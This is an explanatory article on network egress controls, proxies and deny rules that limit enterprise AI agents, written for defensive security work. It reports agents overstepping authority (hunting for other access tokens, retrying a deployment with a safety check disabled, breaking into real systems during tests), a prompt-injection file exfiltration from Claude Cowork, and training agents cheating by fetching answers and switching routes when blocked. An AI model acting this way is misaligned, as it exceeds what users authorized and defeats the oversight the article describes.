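# Network egress controls and deny rules for destructive tools in enterprise AI agents

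## How an AI agent can cause damage, and the two controls

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. Companies use agents to fix software, answer customer cases and process invoices, and give them the credentials, file access and connections to business systems they need. The same access would let an agent leak a customer database or delete a production server. Two kinds of technical control limit that harm. Egress controls restrict where an agent's network traffic can go, and companies usually also log what the agent sent. Deny rules block whole classes of destructive operations, such as deleting a database, before they run. Both controls sit outside the model, so they don't depend on the model behaving well.

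### The tool-call loop

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent through a harness, the software that connects the model to its instructions, its tools and the environment in which commands run. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, documentation from the company that makes the Claude models, sets out the loop for tools that run on the customer's side:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with a list of the available tools and the form of input that each one takes.
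2. The model replies with a tool call, which consists of the name of a tool and a set of arguments in a structured format.
3. The harness runs the operation and captures the output.
4. The harness sends the conversation back to the model with the output added.
5. The model either makes another tool call or writes a final answer, which ends the loop.

According to the documentation, "The model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary software receives the model's request and can block it before it is executed. Deny rules work at that point, while egress controls act slightly later, when the running operation tries to open a network connection.

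One instruction from a user can send the agent through this loop many times. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the harness of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Bolin (2026) notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user. The main output is the set of changes on the machine, and the closing message may be a single line, so someone who reads only the message learns little about what the agent did.

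The most powerful common tool is a shell, a program that runs typed commands with the permissions of the account it runs under. Codex's shell tool takes little more than a command, a working directory and a time limit, so the same tool can read a file, delete a directory or upload an archive. Connectors are ready-made links to business applications such as a mail system or a code host. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI applications to outside systems. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026). By July 2026 developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026).

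Where a tool runs determines who can refuse its calls. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers. The customer decides whether to enable these tools, but a call has usually already run by the time the customer's harness receives a record of it. Controls can also miss tools that run on the customer's own machines. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox, which limits file and network access, covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, says that a harness does not inherently isolate anything. A company that restricts its agent's shell may therefore still have unrestricted connectors.

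### Four causes of harmful action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

An overeager action is meant to help with the user's task but exceeds what the user authorized. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and searched configuration files for other access tokens without asking for permission. Such behavior is hard to catch because it is, up to a point, reasonable problem-solving.

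An agent makes an honest mistake when it gets the facts wrong. For example, it might delete a resource it believes is left over from testing when other teams are using it.

In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions that redirect the agent from its task. For example, a file the agent opens during routine work might contain an instruction to send the machine's stored passwords to an outside address.

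The remaining cause is a misaligned model, which in the standard case pursues its own goal. The auto-mode post gives no example and says Anthropic did not see this in practice. In September 2026, however, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one, a model uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. Anthropic judged the conduct misaligned because the models pursued their task recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned exercise.

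Those incidents do not fit the scheme well. Reckless pursuit of an assigned task is close to overeagerness, but the models had also been wrongly told that they had no internet access, so honest mistake may also have played a part. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. It revised that view only after rereading the models' reasoning, rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examining the models' internal activity. If the developer needs weeks and full transcripts to establish the cause, a company cannot expect to do so in the moment before a command runs.

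### Why the cause can stay unknown

The company does not have to identify the cause to prevent the damage. "In all four cases, the defense is to block the action," the auto-mode post states. A deletion command has the same effect on a database whether the agent that issued it was confused or hijacked, so a control that blocks the command covers every cause. *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic's later post on its own safeguards, gives a similar example. If credentials never enter the agent's environment, nobody can extract them from there, whether a careless user, the model or an attacker makes the attempt.

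Defenses that target a specific cause of damage cover fewer cases. A filter that scans incoming documents for planted instructions won't stop an overeager agent that has received none. A classifier (a model that judges whether a proposed tool call should go ahead) can cover more cases, but it has to infer what the user meant to authorize.

A control that blocks an action regardless of cause also blocks it when there is a good reason for it, so a rule against deleting databases will stop a deletion the user wants. The argument for ignoring the cause is also stronger for a single action than for a sequence, because a blocked agent may try another route. In one case from Anthropic's log, an agent's deployment command failed a safety check, and the agent retried with the check switched off. According to Anthropic's containment post, more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better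 at finding ways around restrictions, including ways nobody thought to forbid. An agent that has made an honest mistake will probably stop when a rule blocks its command, but one that is following an attacker's instructions or is set on finishing its task may well keep trying. To work regardless of cause, a control therefore also has to cover the other routes to the same effect.

### Disclosure and destruction

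Most of the damage considered here is either disclosure, in which data leaves the company's control, or destruction, in which data or infrastructure is lost.

Anthropic's log has examples of both. One agent prepared to share a script for debugging by posting it to an outside code-sharing service, although the user might have considered the contents confidential. Another agent, asked to "clean up old branches", listed matching branches (parallel versions of a codebase) on the shared server and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on the local machine.

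Disclosure and destruction call for different defenses because companies discover them and recover from them differently. Disclosure leaves the original data in place, so everything keeps working and the company may not notice. Anthropic's containment post notes that when a poisoned tool result has steered an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorized call. A company can cancel a leaked password, but it cannot recall a leaked customer file, and OpenAI's guide warns that "disclosure cannot always be undone." Companies tend to notice destruction sooner because something stops working, and they can often restore what they lost from a backup if the agent could not reach the backup too.

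An agent can also destroy data without disrupting any service. In May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies issued guidance describing a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has broad rights to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the evidence that an investigator would need.

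Some harm fits neither category. OpenAI's guide describes a hypothetical invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may be within the rules, but renewal commits the company to a contract, which was never part of the task. Neither an egress control nor a rule against deletions would stop the payment. OpenAI's remedy is an approval step that the agent cannot complete by itself.

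### Egress control, egress monitoring and deny rules

Egress is outbound network traffic. *Ingress & Egress Filtering*, a guidance page from Ireland's national cybersecurity agency (NCSC), defines egress filtering as "monitoring, controlling and restricting traffic leaving a network." For agents, restricting traffic should be considered separately from monitoring it, because monitoring alone does not prevent damage.

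An egress control is a restriction, enforced outside the model, on the network destinations and requests that an agent may use. The strict form combines default deny, which refuses everything not explicitly permitted, with an allowlist of the destinations that the agent's work requires. Egress monitoring means recording and reviewing the agent's outbound traffic to detect what it attempted or sent. Monitoring alone does not prevent a leak, but OpenAI's guide explains that the record lets responders distinguish an unsafe attempt that a control blocked from a leak that went through. A proxy, an intermediary through which the agent's traffic has to pass, can both enforce the restrictions and record the traffic.

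A deny rule blocks a named class of tool calls before they run, even if other rules permit them. According to Anthropic's documentation, the Claude Code harness checks deny rules before any rule that would allow the call or ask the user about it. The harness, not the model, enforces these rules. Anthropic also notes that instructions in a prompt can change what the model attempts but not what Claude Code allows.

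Egress controls mainly address disclosure, and deny rules for destructive tools mainly address destruction. Each offers only a little protection against the other kind of damage. An egress control can't stop an agent from deleting a local folder, because the deletion sends no network traffic. Deleting a cloud database does send traffic, but it goes to the cloud provider, which will be on the allowlist if the agent works with it every day. A deny rule can block a particular upload tool, but this helps less if the agent also has a shell, because a shell offers so many ways to send data that any list of forbidden commands is likely to be incomplete. OpenAI's guide warns that a shell combined with unrestricted egress can bypass higher-level controls.

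The ideas behind both controls are much older than AI agents. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) uses the term confinement for letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. Least privilege, the principle that a user or program should have only the access its job requires, dates from the same decade. In 2009, the US standards institute NIST published *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy*, which told organizations to block all outbound traffic they had not expressly permitted. It acknowledged that most were laxer about outgoing connections because their staff used so many outside services.

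An AI agent can use more of its available access than conventional software does. Conventional software typically follows a path its developers fixed in advance, so it may run for years without using a permission it doesn't need. An agent chooses among its tools as it runs, at software speed, and text it reads along the way can change its choices.

### Reachable surface, blast radius and maximum completed effect

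To compare one deployment with another, OpenAI's guide uses three measures:

| Term | Meaning in OpenAI's guide |
| --- | --- |
| Reachable surface | Everything open to the agent: the data and systems it has access to, the operations it can perform and the places it can send traffic |
| Effective blast radius | The harm still possible after the security controls have been enforced |
| Maximum completed effect | The most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision |

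Anthropic uses "blast radius" more loosely, to mean how much damage a failure could do, and observes that this grows as models gain abilities and access. OpenAI's narrower sense is more useful for judging controls because it counts only the damage that is still possible with the controls in place.

The guide also counts only enforced controls as shrinking the blast radius. In its example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the code repository contains instructions to install an unapproved software package and disable a security test. Telling the agent to ignore such instructions is a weak defense and would not reliably shrink the blast radius. A repository policy that blocks the change does shrink it. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but the proposal does not reach production.

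The guide's main example is an agent that summarizes customer cases and drafts replies. The agent can read sensitive records and prepare messages to people outside the company. If a person must approve every message, the agent can't send one on its own, but it has still read the records and could still disclose them through another path it is allowed to use. OpenAI concludes that the company should limit both the data the agent can read and the ways it can affect the outside world.

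If the agent in this case also had a tool for fetching web pages, it could, at worst, disclose every record it could read, however carefully the staff checked the drafts. An egress allowlist would limit the disclosure to whatever the agent could send through the permitted destinations. If the agent could also alter the case database, a deny rule on the delete operation would protect the records from deletion. The allowlist would do little to prevent deletion, because the agent would need its connection to the database for ordinary work.

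## How egress control and monitoring work

An egress control can act only on the parts of a request it can read. A traditional firewall reads the destination IP address. A simple proxy reads the hostname, and a proxy that decrypts traffic can read the whole request, including its credential.

When an agent runs a command to upload a file to a web service, the request meets four enforcement points on its way out in a thorough deployment: the isolation around the agent's environment, name resolution, a hostname allowlist and a check of the decrypted request.

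### Isolation and the only route out

The agent's commands run in a container, virtual machine or similar sandbox that has no network connection of its own. In one setup from Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, the operator cuts the container off from all networks and gives it a single socket, a local communication channel that leads to a proxy outside, so direct connections to other machines fail. The manual for NVIDIA's agent sandbox, *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, describes much the same arrangement for containers. The sandbox's virtual machines have no network device. Isolation doesn't separate package downloads from data theft, but it forces both through a proxy that might.

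For agents in its build pipelines, GitHub's firewall uses operating-system rules to redirect web traffic to the proxy, and a second set of rules on the host machine drops traffic sent by any other route. If the proxy crashes, traffic stops. Someone with administrator rights on the host could delete the host rules and let traffic out unfiltered, but GitHub accepts this risk because that person could already read the secrets. GitHub's *Security Architecture* explains that GitHub rejected a fully disconnected environment because the agents start MCP servers, which start further processes, and each would have needed its own network setup.

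Most deployments also set environment variables such as HTTPS_PROXY, which tell programs where to find the proxy. Programs can ignore these variables, so setting them doesn't enforce use of the proxy. According to Anthropic's deployment guide, the standard web-request function in Node.js, a common platform for running JavaScript, ignores them by default, and code that the agent writes can clear them. If the environment also has a direct route to the internet, a program that ignores the variables bypasses the proxy, and its traffic is neither filtered nor logged. Without that route, the program's connection fails. In Claude Code's sandbox, according to Anthropic's documentation, package managers work once the operator has allowed their host, but most database drivers can't connect even to an allowed host because they don't use the proxy.

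Containment comes from the missing route rather than from the settings, which only provide connectivity. An operator can test this by clearing the variables inside the sandbox and trying to connect. The test is worth running because Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations reached real companies from an environment that was supposed to be offline.

### Name resolution and metadata addresses

Before connecting to a host, a program normally looks up the host's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). The lookup is itself an outbound message, and the name being looked up can carry data. GitHub's firewall lets agents query only approved DNS servers, Google's by default, which blocks queries sent directly to an attacker's server. An attacker can still receive data through an approved public server, because it passes queries about unfamiliar names on to whoever runs the domain. A safer design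 has the proxy check each name against the allowlist before looking it up, as Claude Code's sandbox proxy does.

After looking up a hostname, the proxy can check the IP address it resolves to. This check matters most on cloud machines, where 169.254.169.254 usually leads to a metadata service that can give programs on the machine temporary credentials for its cloud account. An agent that obtained these credentials could do whatever the machine is allowed to do. Checking only the hostname can't reliably prevent this, because a domain's owner can point its name at any address, including an internal one.

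Claude Code's proxy therefore refuses to connect to an allowed name that resolves only to local addresses, which include the metadata address. Earlier versions connected to whatever address the name resolved to. The operator can still explicitly permit a local address. The proxy also skips the check when it forwards traffic through a corporate proxy, because the corporate proxy does the lookup. NVIDIA's sandbox is stricter because no setting can unblock the range that contains the metadata address.

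### Addresses, hostnames and whole requests

Rules based on IP addresses suit a company's own servers, whose addresses usually stay the same, but work badly for cloud services. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a security framework for agents on the container platform Kubernetes, explains that programs reach these services by name while the addresses behind the names change. A fixed list of allowed addresses will eventually block the service. Allowing the provider's whole address range avoids that, but the range also covers the provider's other customers, and an attacker can become a customer for a few dollars. Filtering by name is not available everywhere. In late 2026, the network policies built into Amazon's managed Kubernetes service still could not do it, so customers had to add other software or force traffic through a proxy.

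A hostname allowlist can work without decrypting traffic, because a program normally sends the hostname unencrypted when it opens an encrypted web connection. GitHub's proxy checks that name against a blocklist and then an allowlist, and refuses any host that is on the blocklist or missing from the allowlist. Checking the blocklist first lets a company allow a whole domain except for one internal host.

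The proxy has no other information about the request, so it can't distinguish a download from an upload, or one customer's account from another's. The hostname also comes from the program inside the sandbox, which may be hostile. Anthropic warns that code in its sandbox could therefore reach hosts outside the allowlist.

To read more, the proxy has to decrypt. It ends the encrypted connection itself, reads the request, then opens a second encrypted connection to the real destination. The operator installs the proxy's certificate in the agent's environment so that programs there accept the proxy in place of the real site. The proxy can then check three more things:

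- the method, which states whether the request reads (GET) or sends and changes something (POST, PUT, DELETE)
- the path, which identifies the part of the service
- the credential, which identifies the account

Decryption breaks programs that accept only one particular certificate, and anyone who steals the proxy's key may be able to read or alter the traffic. GitHub reduces this risk by creating a new certificate authority for each run, valid for a day at most, and leaves decryption off by default. NVIDIA's proxy decrypts traffic by default, but it lets through requests with any method and path to an allowed host until the operator writes request rules for that host.

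| Enforcement point | What it can read | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network isolation | Whether traffic is going to the proxy | The final destination and everything the agent sends |
| Name and address check | The hostname and the address behind it | What the agent does once connected |
| Hostname allowlist | The host and port | Method, path, content and account |
| Decrypting proxy | The full web request, including its credential | Whether the user wanted the request, and any data the agent encrypted beforehand |

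### The Avalon-M1 proxy

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually complete version of such a proxy. The researchers built it while training a language model to work in teams of agents. The training rewarded success, which gave the model a reason to look up answers when it could. In some tasks the agents had to repair known bugs in public software whose official repairs were on the internet. The researchers first removed the repair from the agents' local copy of the code. In a later audit, they found that agents in 24 of 66 sessions had fetched the project's code or the repair from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, against 0.05 for the rest.

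The researchers could not always cut off the network, because many tasks involved installing packages or downloading models. They also could not rely on anything inside the sandbox, because the agents had administrator rights there and could rewrite almost any file. They therefore put the rules outside the sandbox, in the proxy and in a separate network policy.

Each sandbox has its own policy, which starts with an ordered list of allow and deny rules that can match on host, path and method. Ready-made rules for common package registries come next, followed by a default deny. The proxy applies the policy to every request inside the encrypted connection, so approving one request doesn't approve the next one on the same connection.

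The order of the rules matters because even a legitimate package registry can be a way around them. In some tasks, the public registry for the Go programming language also offered later versions of the project the agent was supposed to repair. The researchers put deny rules for that project and its copies ahead of the ready-made rules allowing Go packages, so the agent could still install other packages. If the ready-made rules had come first, they would have let the repaired version through as well.

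The policy can change during a task. Setup often needs broad access to fetch code and install software, so the environment starts with a broad policy and switches to a narrower one before the agent's first command. The switch isn't complete until the proxy has closed every connection opened under the old policy, including those still waiting for a reply. Otherwise, a process left over from setup could keep using a connection that the new policy forbids. In Claude Code's auto mode, access can change with each command. A classifier reviews the hosts requested for each command, and an approval lasts only while that command runs. The company can lock its allowlist to prevent these requests from widening it.

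When the Avalon-M1 proxy refuses a request, it returns an error with the reason, so the tool fails at once. A program that gets no answer may wait for minutes and try again, and an agent can easily mistake the silence for an outage. But the reason also informs an agent looking for a way around the rule. Zarov and colleagues found that closing one route often moved the cheating to another. Claude Code also names the blocked host in its error message, and by default Claude may then ask to run the same command outside the sandbox. Depending on the settings, a user or a classifier reviews that request, or it goes unreviewed. Companies that use informative refusals should turn this retry off in Claude Code's managed settings.

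An audit mode logs traffic that the policy would refuse but lets it through, so operators can find missing permissions before enforcement interrupts anyone's work. In NVIDIA's sandbox, audit is the default for request rules. The proxy still blocks unlisted hosts, but if an operator limits an allowed service to reading and never switches to enforcement, the agent can still write to it and the proxy only logs the violations.

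The cheating figures show why the researchers needed the proxy, but not how well it worked. Zarov and colleagues mostly worried about what agents could bring in, whereas a company trying to prevent disclosure worries about what agents send out. Such a company can often allow most reading and restrict sending, although a read request can also carry data out in its URL path.

### Credentials that stay at the proxy

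Several products keep credentials out of the agent's environment by holding the real credential at the proxy and putting a meaningless placeholder in the sandbox. When a program sends a request with the placeholder, the proxy checks the destination, inserts the real credential and forwards the request. Claude Code offers this as an option, and Docker's agent sandboxes do the same. NVIDIA ties each placeholder to particular hosts, ports and paths, so the proxy won't insert a credential for one service into a request to another.

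The proxy usually has to decrypt a request to replace the placeholder with the real credential. If an operator of Claude Code turns on placeholders but forgets to turn on decryption, the placeholder reaches the service unchanged and the login fails, but the credential is not exposed. Leaving out the list of hosts that may receive the credential is more dangerous, because the proxy then inserts the credential in requests to every host on the allowlist.

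Keeping the credential at the proxy prevents its theft but not its misuse, because the agent can still send any request the proxy will accept. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a narrower arrangement for code changes in the web version of Claude Code. The sandbox holds a credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. When the agent pushes code (sends its changes to the shared repository), the proxy checks this credential, the repository and the branch, and only then attaches the real GitHub token. If the agent tries to push to the main branch instead of its assigned one, the proxy doesn't attach the token.

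### Five requests under a small policy

Suppose a company has a coding agent that works on one billing program. A hypothetical policy for it might have five rules. The proxy goes through them in order and applies the first one that fits:

1. Refuse any host that resolves to a local or metadata address.
2. Allow read requests to the approved package registry.
3. Allow text generation and file uploads at the model provider's API if the request carries this session's token, which the proxy replaces with the company's key.
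4. Allow code pushes to the agent's own branch of the billing repository if the request carries this session's credential.
5. Refuse everything else and state the reason.

| Request | Hostname allowlist alone | Full policy | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Download a package | Allow | Allow | Rule 2 permits reading from this registry |
| Call the model | Allow | Allow | Rule 3 applies because the session's token is present |
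| Push a bug fix | Allow | Allow | The repository, branch and credential all match rule 4 |
| Upload a file to an unknown host | Refuse | Refuse | No rule permits the host, so rule 5 applies |
| Upload a file to the model provider with a stranger's key | Allow | Refuse | The session's token is missing, so rule 3 doesn't apply and rule 5 does |

The hostname allowlist gets four of the five right but lets a theft through. Adding the path wouldn't help, since the agent has legitimate reasons to upload files to the same place. Only the credential distinguishes the theft from a legitimate upload. The code push needs a more specialized check because Git, the version-control system, puts the branch name in the request body, which a rule on host, path and method doesn't check.

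The permitted requests still carry some risk. The package may contain malicious code, and the model call sends whatever is in the agent's conversation to the model provider. Podala Narasimha lists the model connection as a remaining way for data to leave that no egress rule can block, because the agent can't work without it. The company has to rely on its contract with the provider and on keeping sensitive data out of the conversation.

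### How files left Claude Cowork through an approved domain

The last request in the table is modeled on a real case. In January 2026, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work. Cowork ran its commands in a virtual machine on the user's computer, and an allowlist blocked access to most of the internet. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor showed how to get files out. Willison (2026), who writes about AI security, publicized the finding on January 14.

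PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a user who connected a folder of confidential property records and gave Cowork a document from elsewhere that contained hidden instructions. When the user asked for an analysis of the records, the agent followed the instructions and uploaded a loan estimate to the attacker's Anthropic account, without needing human approval at any step. The attacker could then use that account to ask Claude about the estimate, which contained financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers.

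The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In a second test, Claude Opus 4.5, which PromptArmor considered more resistant to prompt injection, sent out customer records. Researchers ran both tests, and neither PromptArmor nor Anthropic describes a theft from a real customer.

Cowork's allowlist included the address of Anthropic's API because the product can't work without it. The same address accepts file uploads from every other Anthropic customer. The proxy found the hostname on its list and let the file through. According to Anthropic, the sandbox worked as intended, but the data still got out.

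Anthropic now recommends treating each allowlist entry as a "capability grant" rather than, as it previously did, a filter on destinations. The agent gains every function available at an allowed address, so a company adding a domain should ask what the agent could do there and who else could receive the result. If the service lets anyone open an account and store files, almost anyone could receive it.

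Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, reported on January 16 that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating the virtual machine. Anthropic later described its fix, a second proxy that intercepts traffic to the company's API and accepts only requests with the token issued to that session. The proxy rejects requests that use an attacker's key, even though the key is valid.

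Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine, which is surprising because other designs keep enforcement outside the agent's reach. Anthropic says its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's, so the check has to happen where the session's origin is known. An agent that took full control of the virtual machine could presumably interfere with the proxy. A proxy on the user's computer, just outside the virtual machine, could in principle make the same check and be less exposed to the agent.

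Anthropic lists the case among risks it missed. But according to PromptArmor, the researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the flaw in the Claude.ai chat product, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. If so, Anthropic released a new product with a weakness it already knew about.

Tying requests to the session's token stops uploads to a stranger's account, but it doesn't stop the agent from publishing secrets through its own account. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) warns that a hijacked agent could place secrets in issues, pull requests and comments, which anyone can read on a public project. Those requests would use the correct host and credential. A sample policy from NVIDIA blocks such posts by allowing the agent to read code on GitHub while refusing every request that would create or change something. That works for an agent that only needs to read, but if the agent's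 job is to answer public issues, the company has to review what it posts or keep secrets out of its reach.

### What to record and when to raise an alarm

Since every request passes through the proxy, the proxy is also the best place to record them. NVIDIA's sample entry for a refused request gives the decision, host, method, path and reason, which is enough to see that an agent tried to open an issue on a project it was only allowed to read. A company investigating a leak will want more:

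- the time, the session and the user who started the task
- the program that made the request and the address it connected to
- an identifier for the account or credential, but never the secret itself
- the amount of data sent and received

The account identifier would have mattered most in the Cowork case. A log of only hosts, methods and paths would have shown a file upload to Anthropic, which Cowork might do on an ordinary day. Podala Narasimha also recommends linking each log entry to the user's request, the tool call and any approval, so that responders can trace the instruction to its effect.

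Companies also have to decide which requests to log. Coder's agent firewall has one setting that records only blocked requests and two more detailed ones that record all requests. Recording only blocked requests saves space, but that log would have been empty after the Cowork upload, because the proxy had allowed it. The records may also be in more than one place. GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* records web requests in the proxy's log and other traffic in the operating system's log. The agent should not be able to change any of these records. The hypothetical patching agent in the Australian guidance deleted firewall logs because its permissions allowed it.

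A new destination is the simplest warning sign. Under default deny, it shows up as a refused request, and NVIDIA's sandbox can hold the request for an operator to approve. Operators should consider each request carefully, because approval widens the policy and the change lasts until someone destroys the sandbox. After the Cowork case, it makes sense to also treat an unfamiliar path or account on an approved host as a new destination.

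Repeated refusals are harder to interpret because they can come from a prompt injection or from an allowlist that omits something the agent needs. Podala Narasimha calls a sudden rise in refusals a strong sign of a prompt injection in progress, but does so in a design paper that reports no measurements. NVIDIA tells operators to use refused requests to find omissions in the allowlist. What the agent tried to do is probably more informative than how often it tried. Twenty failed downloads from a package site suggest a gap in the policy, while two attempts to send a file to an unknown host warrant prompt investigation.

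Unusual traffic volume can reveal bulk data theft, but normal volume is hard to define for agents. The harness repeatedly sends the growing conversation to the model, so large transfers to the model provider are normal. Setting a separate baseline for each destination helps. For instance, an agent should send very little to a package registry, so a few megabytes going there would be odd. Volume monitoring won't catch the theft of a password, which is only a few characters long.

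Logging leaves a record that someone may read later, alerting notifies a person while the agent may still be running, and blocking stops the request. An upload can finish in a second, long before anyone opens the alert, so alerting mostly limits what happens next. This works better if the company has rehearsed a way to shut the agent down. Podala Narasimha's version revokes the agent's identity and cuts off its network access in one action. Blocking can prevent the upload, but it interrupts legitimate work whenever the policy is wrong. A reasonable division is to block whatever the policy excludes, raise an alert when permitted traffic looks unusual, and log everything.

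### Isolation also hides the agent from security software

Many companies run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on every computer to monitor programs and files for signs of an attack. When corporate security teams evaluated Cowork, they asked Anthropic why this software couldn't see what the agent was doing. Claude was contained in a virtual machine, which also prevented the EDR software from seeing the commands running inside it. Cowork appeared to the software as a single process.

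So far, Anthropic has responded by letting administrators retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, which it concedes isn't the same as live monitoring. That may rule out Cowork for companies whose compliance rules require them to monitor every computer. An egress proxy outside the virtual machine can restore some visibility by recording traffic as it happens, but it can't show which files the agent opened or changed before it sent anything.

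Anthropic has since moved MCP servers installed on the user's computer out of Cowork's virtual machine, where they were difficult to audit and sometimes broke when the machine was updated. They now run like any other software the user installs, so the customer's security software can monitor them. But the virtual machine's network restrictions no longer apply to them, so administrators have to decide which of these servers to allow.

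## How deny rules for destructive tools work

### The decision before each tool call

Whenever the model requests a tool call, the harness has to run it, refuse it or ask a person. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, a paper about an open-source harness, write this choice as a function of four inputs:

`decision(tool, arguments, state, policy) → allow, ask or deny`

The tool is the operation the model requests, and the arguments are the details it supplies, such as which database to delete. State is the information the harness holds about the session, such as that the agent is supposed to be in read-only mode. The policy is the full set of rules from the company, the user and the harness's defaults. Each rule sets conditions on the tool, the arguments and the state, and specifies an outcome for calls that meet them.

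Agentao starts with built-in checks for calls that are never acceptable. If the session is read-only, it then refuses any call that could change something. Next it applies the deny rules for the current run, and then the rules that can allow a call. If no rule matches, Agentao asks a person when the tool's description requires confirmation, and otherwise runs the call. Because it doesn't deny unmatched calls by default, a destructive tool would run if no rule covered it and its author forgot to mark it as requiring confirmation. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the design depends on accurate tool descriptions, and they report no measurements of how well it works.

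The function is deterministic, but that doesn't help if the model controls its inputs. In one of the paper's examples, a support agent may send a reply to a customer only if the call's "confidence" argument is at least 0.9. The model fills in that argument, so a hijacked model could presumably enter 0.99, and the harness would apply the rule correctly and send the message.

### Why deny comes first and administrators outrank users

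Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches, even if a later one is more specific. In Anthropic's example, a rule denying every command that starts with `aws` also blocks `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files, even if an allow rule names that exact command. A company that wants to block a family of commands with a few exceptions therefore has to write narrower deny rules.

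The inconvenience is worth accepting because allow rules pile up. Users can add one by clicking "don't ask again", and a code repository can come with its own. If a narrow allow rule could override a deny rule, an administrator would have to read the allow rules on every machine to know whether agents could run a certain command. When deny rules come first, adding an allow rule can't unblock anything a deny rule blocks. An ordered list like the Avalon-M1 proxy's is more flexible, but it works best when one team controls the whole list.

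Administrators' rules have to outrank users' rules because otherwise a developer in a hurry, or an agent that can edit settings files, could delete a rule that was in the way. Companies that use Claude Code therefore put their rules in managed settings. For most settings, the higher level replaces the lower one, but permission rules from all levels combine, and a deny rule at any level applies. Developers can therefore add restrictions but can't remove the company's. A repository's allow rules take effect only after the user has agreed to trust the folder, while its deny rules apply immediately because they can only restrict the agent. Administrators can also make Claude Code ignore every permission rule outside managed settings.

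Mods are add-ons that can answer permission checks. An installed mod can override a deny rule if the machine has no managed settings and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login. An API key doesn't count as such a login, so build servers are easy to overlook. On machines with managed settings, mods can't override deny rules unless the company allows it.

### An example policy

Suppose the coding agent for the billing program also has a connection to the customer database, through an MCP server named `billing`. It can use Terraform too, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. A short policy in Claude Code's settings format might look like this:

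```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": [
      "mcp__billing__delete_customer",
      "Bash(terraform destroy *)"
    ],
    "ask": [
      "Bash(git push *)"
    ],
    "allow": [
      "Bash(npm test *)"
    ]
  }
}
```

In a rule such as `Bash(ls *)`, `Bash` is the name of the shell tool and the asterisk stands for any text. A space before the asterisk changes what the pattern covers. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* points out that `Bash(ls *)` doesn't match the unrelated program `lsof`, whereas `Bash(ls*)` does.

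| Call | Outcome | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `delete_customer` in the database | Unavailable | The rule names a whole tool, so Claude Code removes it from the tools it offers the model |
| `terraform destroy` | Deny | The command matches a deny rule |
| `npm test && terraform destroy` | Deny | Claude Code checks each part of a combined command, and one denied part is enough |
| `git push` | Ask | The command matches an ask rule |
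| `npm test` | Allow | The command matches an allow rule |
| A script that removes the same infrastructure | Depends on the permission mode | No rule matches the command |

The policy works for the database only because the server offers deletion as a separate tool. A settings-file rule for an MCP tool can't refer to the tool's arguments, and Claude Code skips any rule that includes them. If the server had a single tool that ran any database query, the company would have to deny the whole tool or write a hook. A hook is a script that Claude Code runs before each call, and it can inspect the full call and refuse it.

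### Four places to refuse a deletion

A company can stop a deletion at several points between the model's request and the data.

| Where | Strength | Typical gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the tool | The model has no such operation to call | Another tool, especially a shell, may have the same effect |
| Match the tool's name or arguments | Fast, predictable and easy to read | Many different commands can produce the same effect |
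| Judge the effect with a classifier | Can catch commands nobody listed | Sometimes misjudges the action or what the user authorized |
| Withhold the permission at the database or cloud account | Applies to every command and program that uses the account | Permissions can be too coarse, and the agent may find another credential |

Removing a tool works well for connectors with many narrow operations, but poorly for a shell, because the agent loses everything else the shell can do.

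Pattern rules block particular commands but leave the shell available. The list of blocked commands is never complete, because a different program, the same program called in a different form, or a script can delete the same files or servers. Claude Code reduces the problem by splitting combined commands and stripping some common wrappers, but Anthropic says that such a rule covers the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program." Pattern rules are therefore mainly useful against ordinary mistakes made with common commands.

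For agents with a narrow job, it's safer to list what they may do than what they may not. If the allowlist omits a useful action, the agent is blocked and somebody complains, but people may not notice that a deny list omits a harmful action until the agent takes it. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode supports the allowlist approach by refusing every call that would otherwise need a person's approval.

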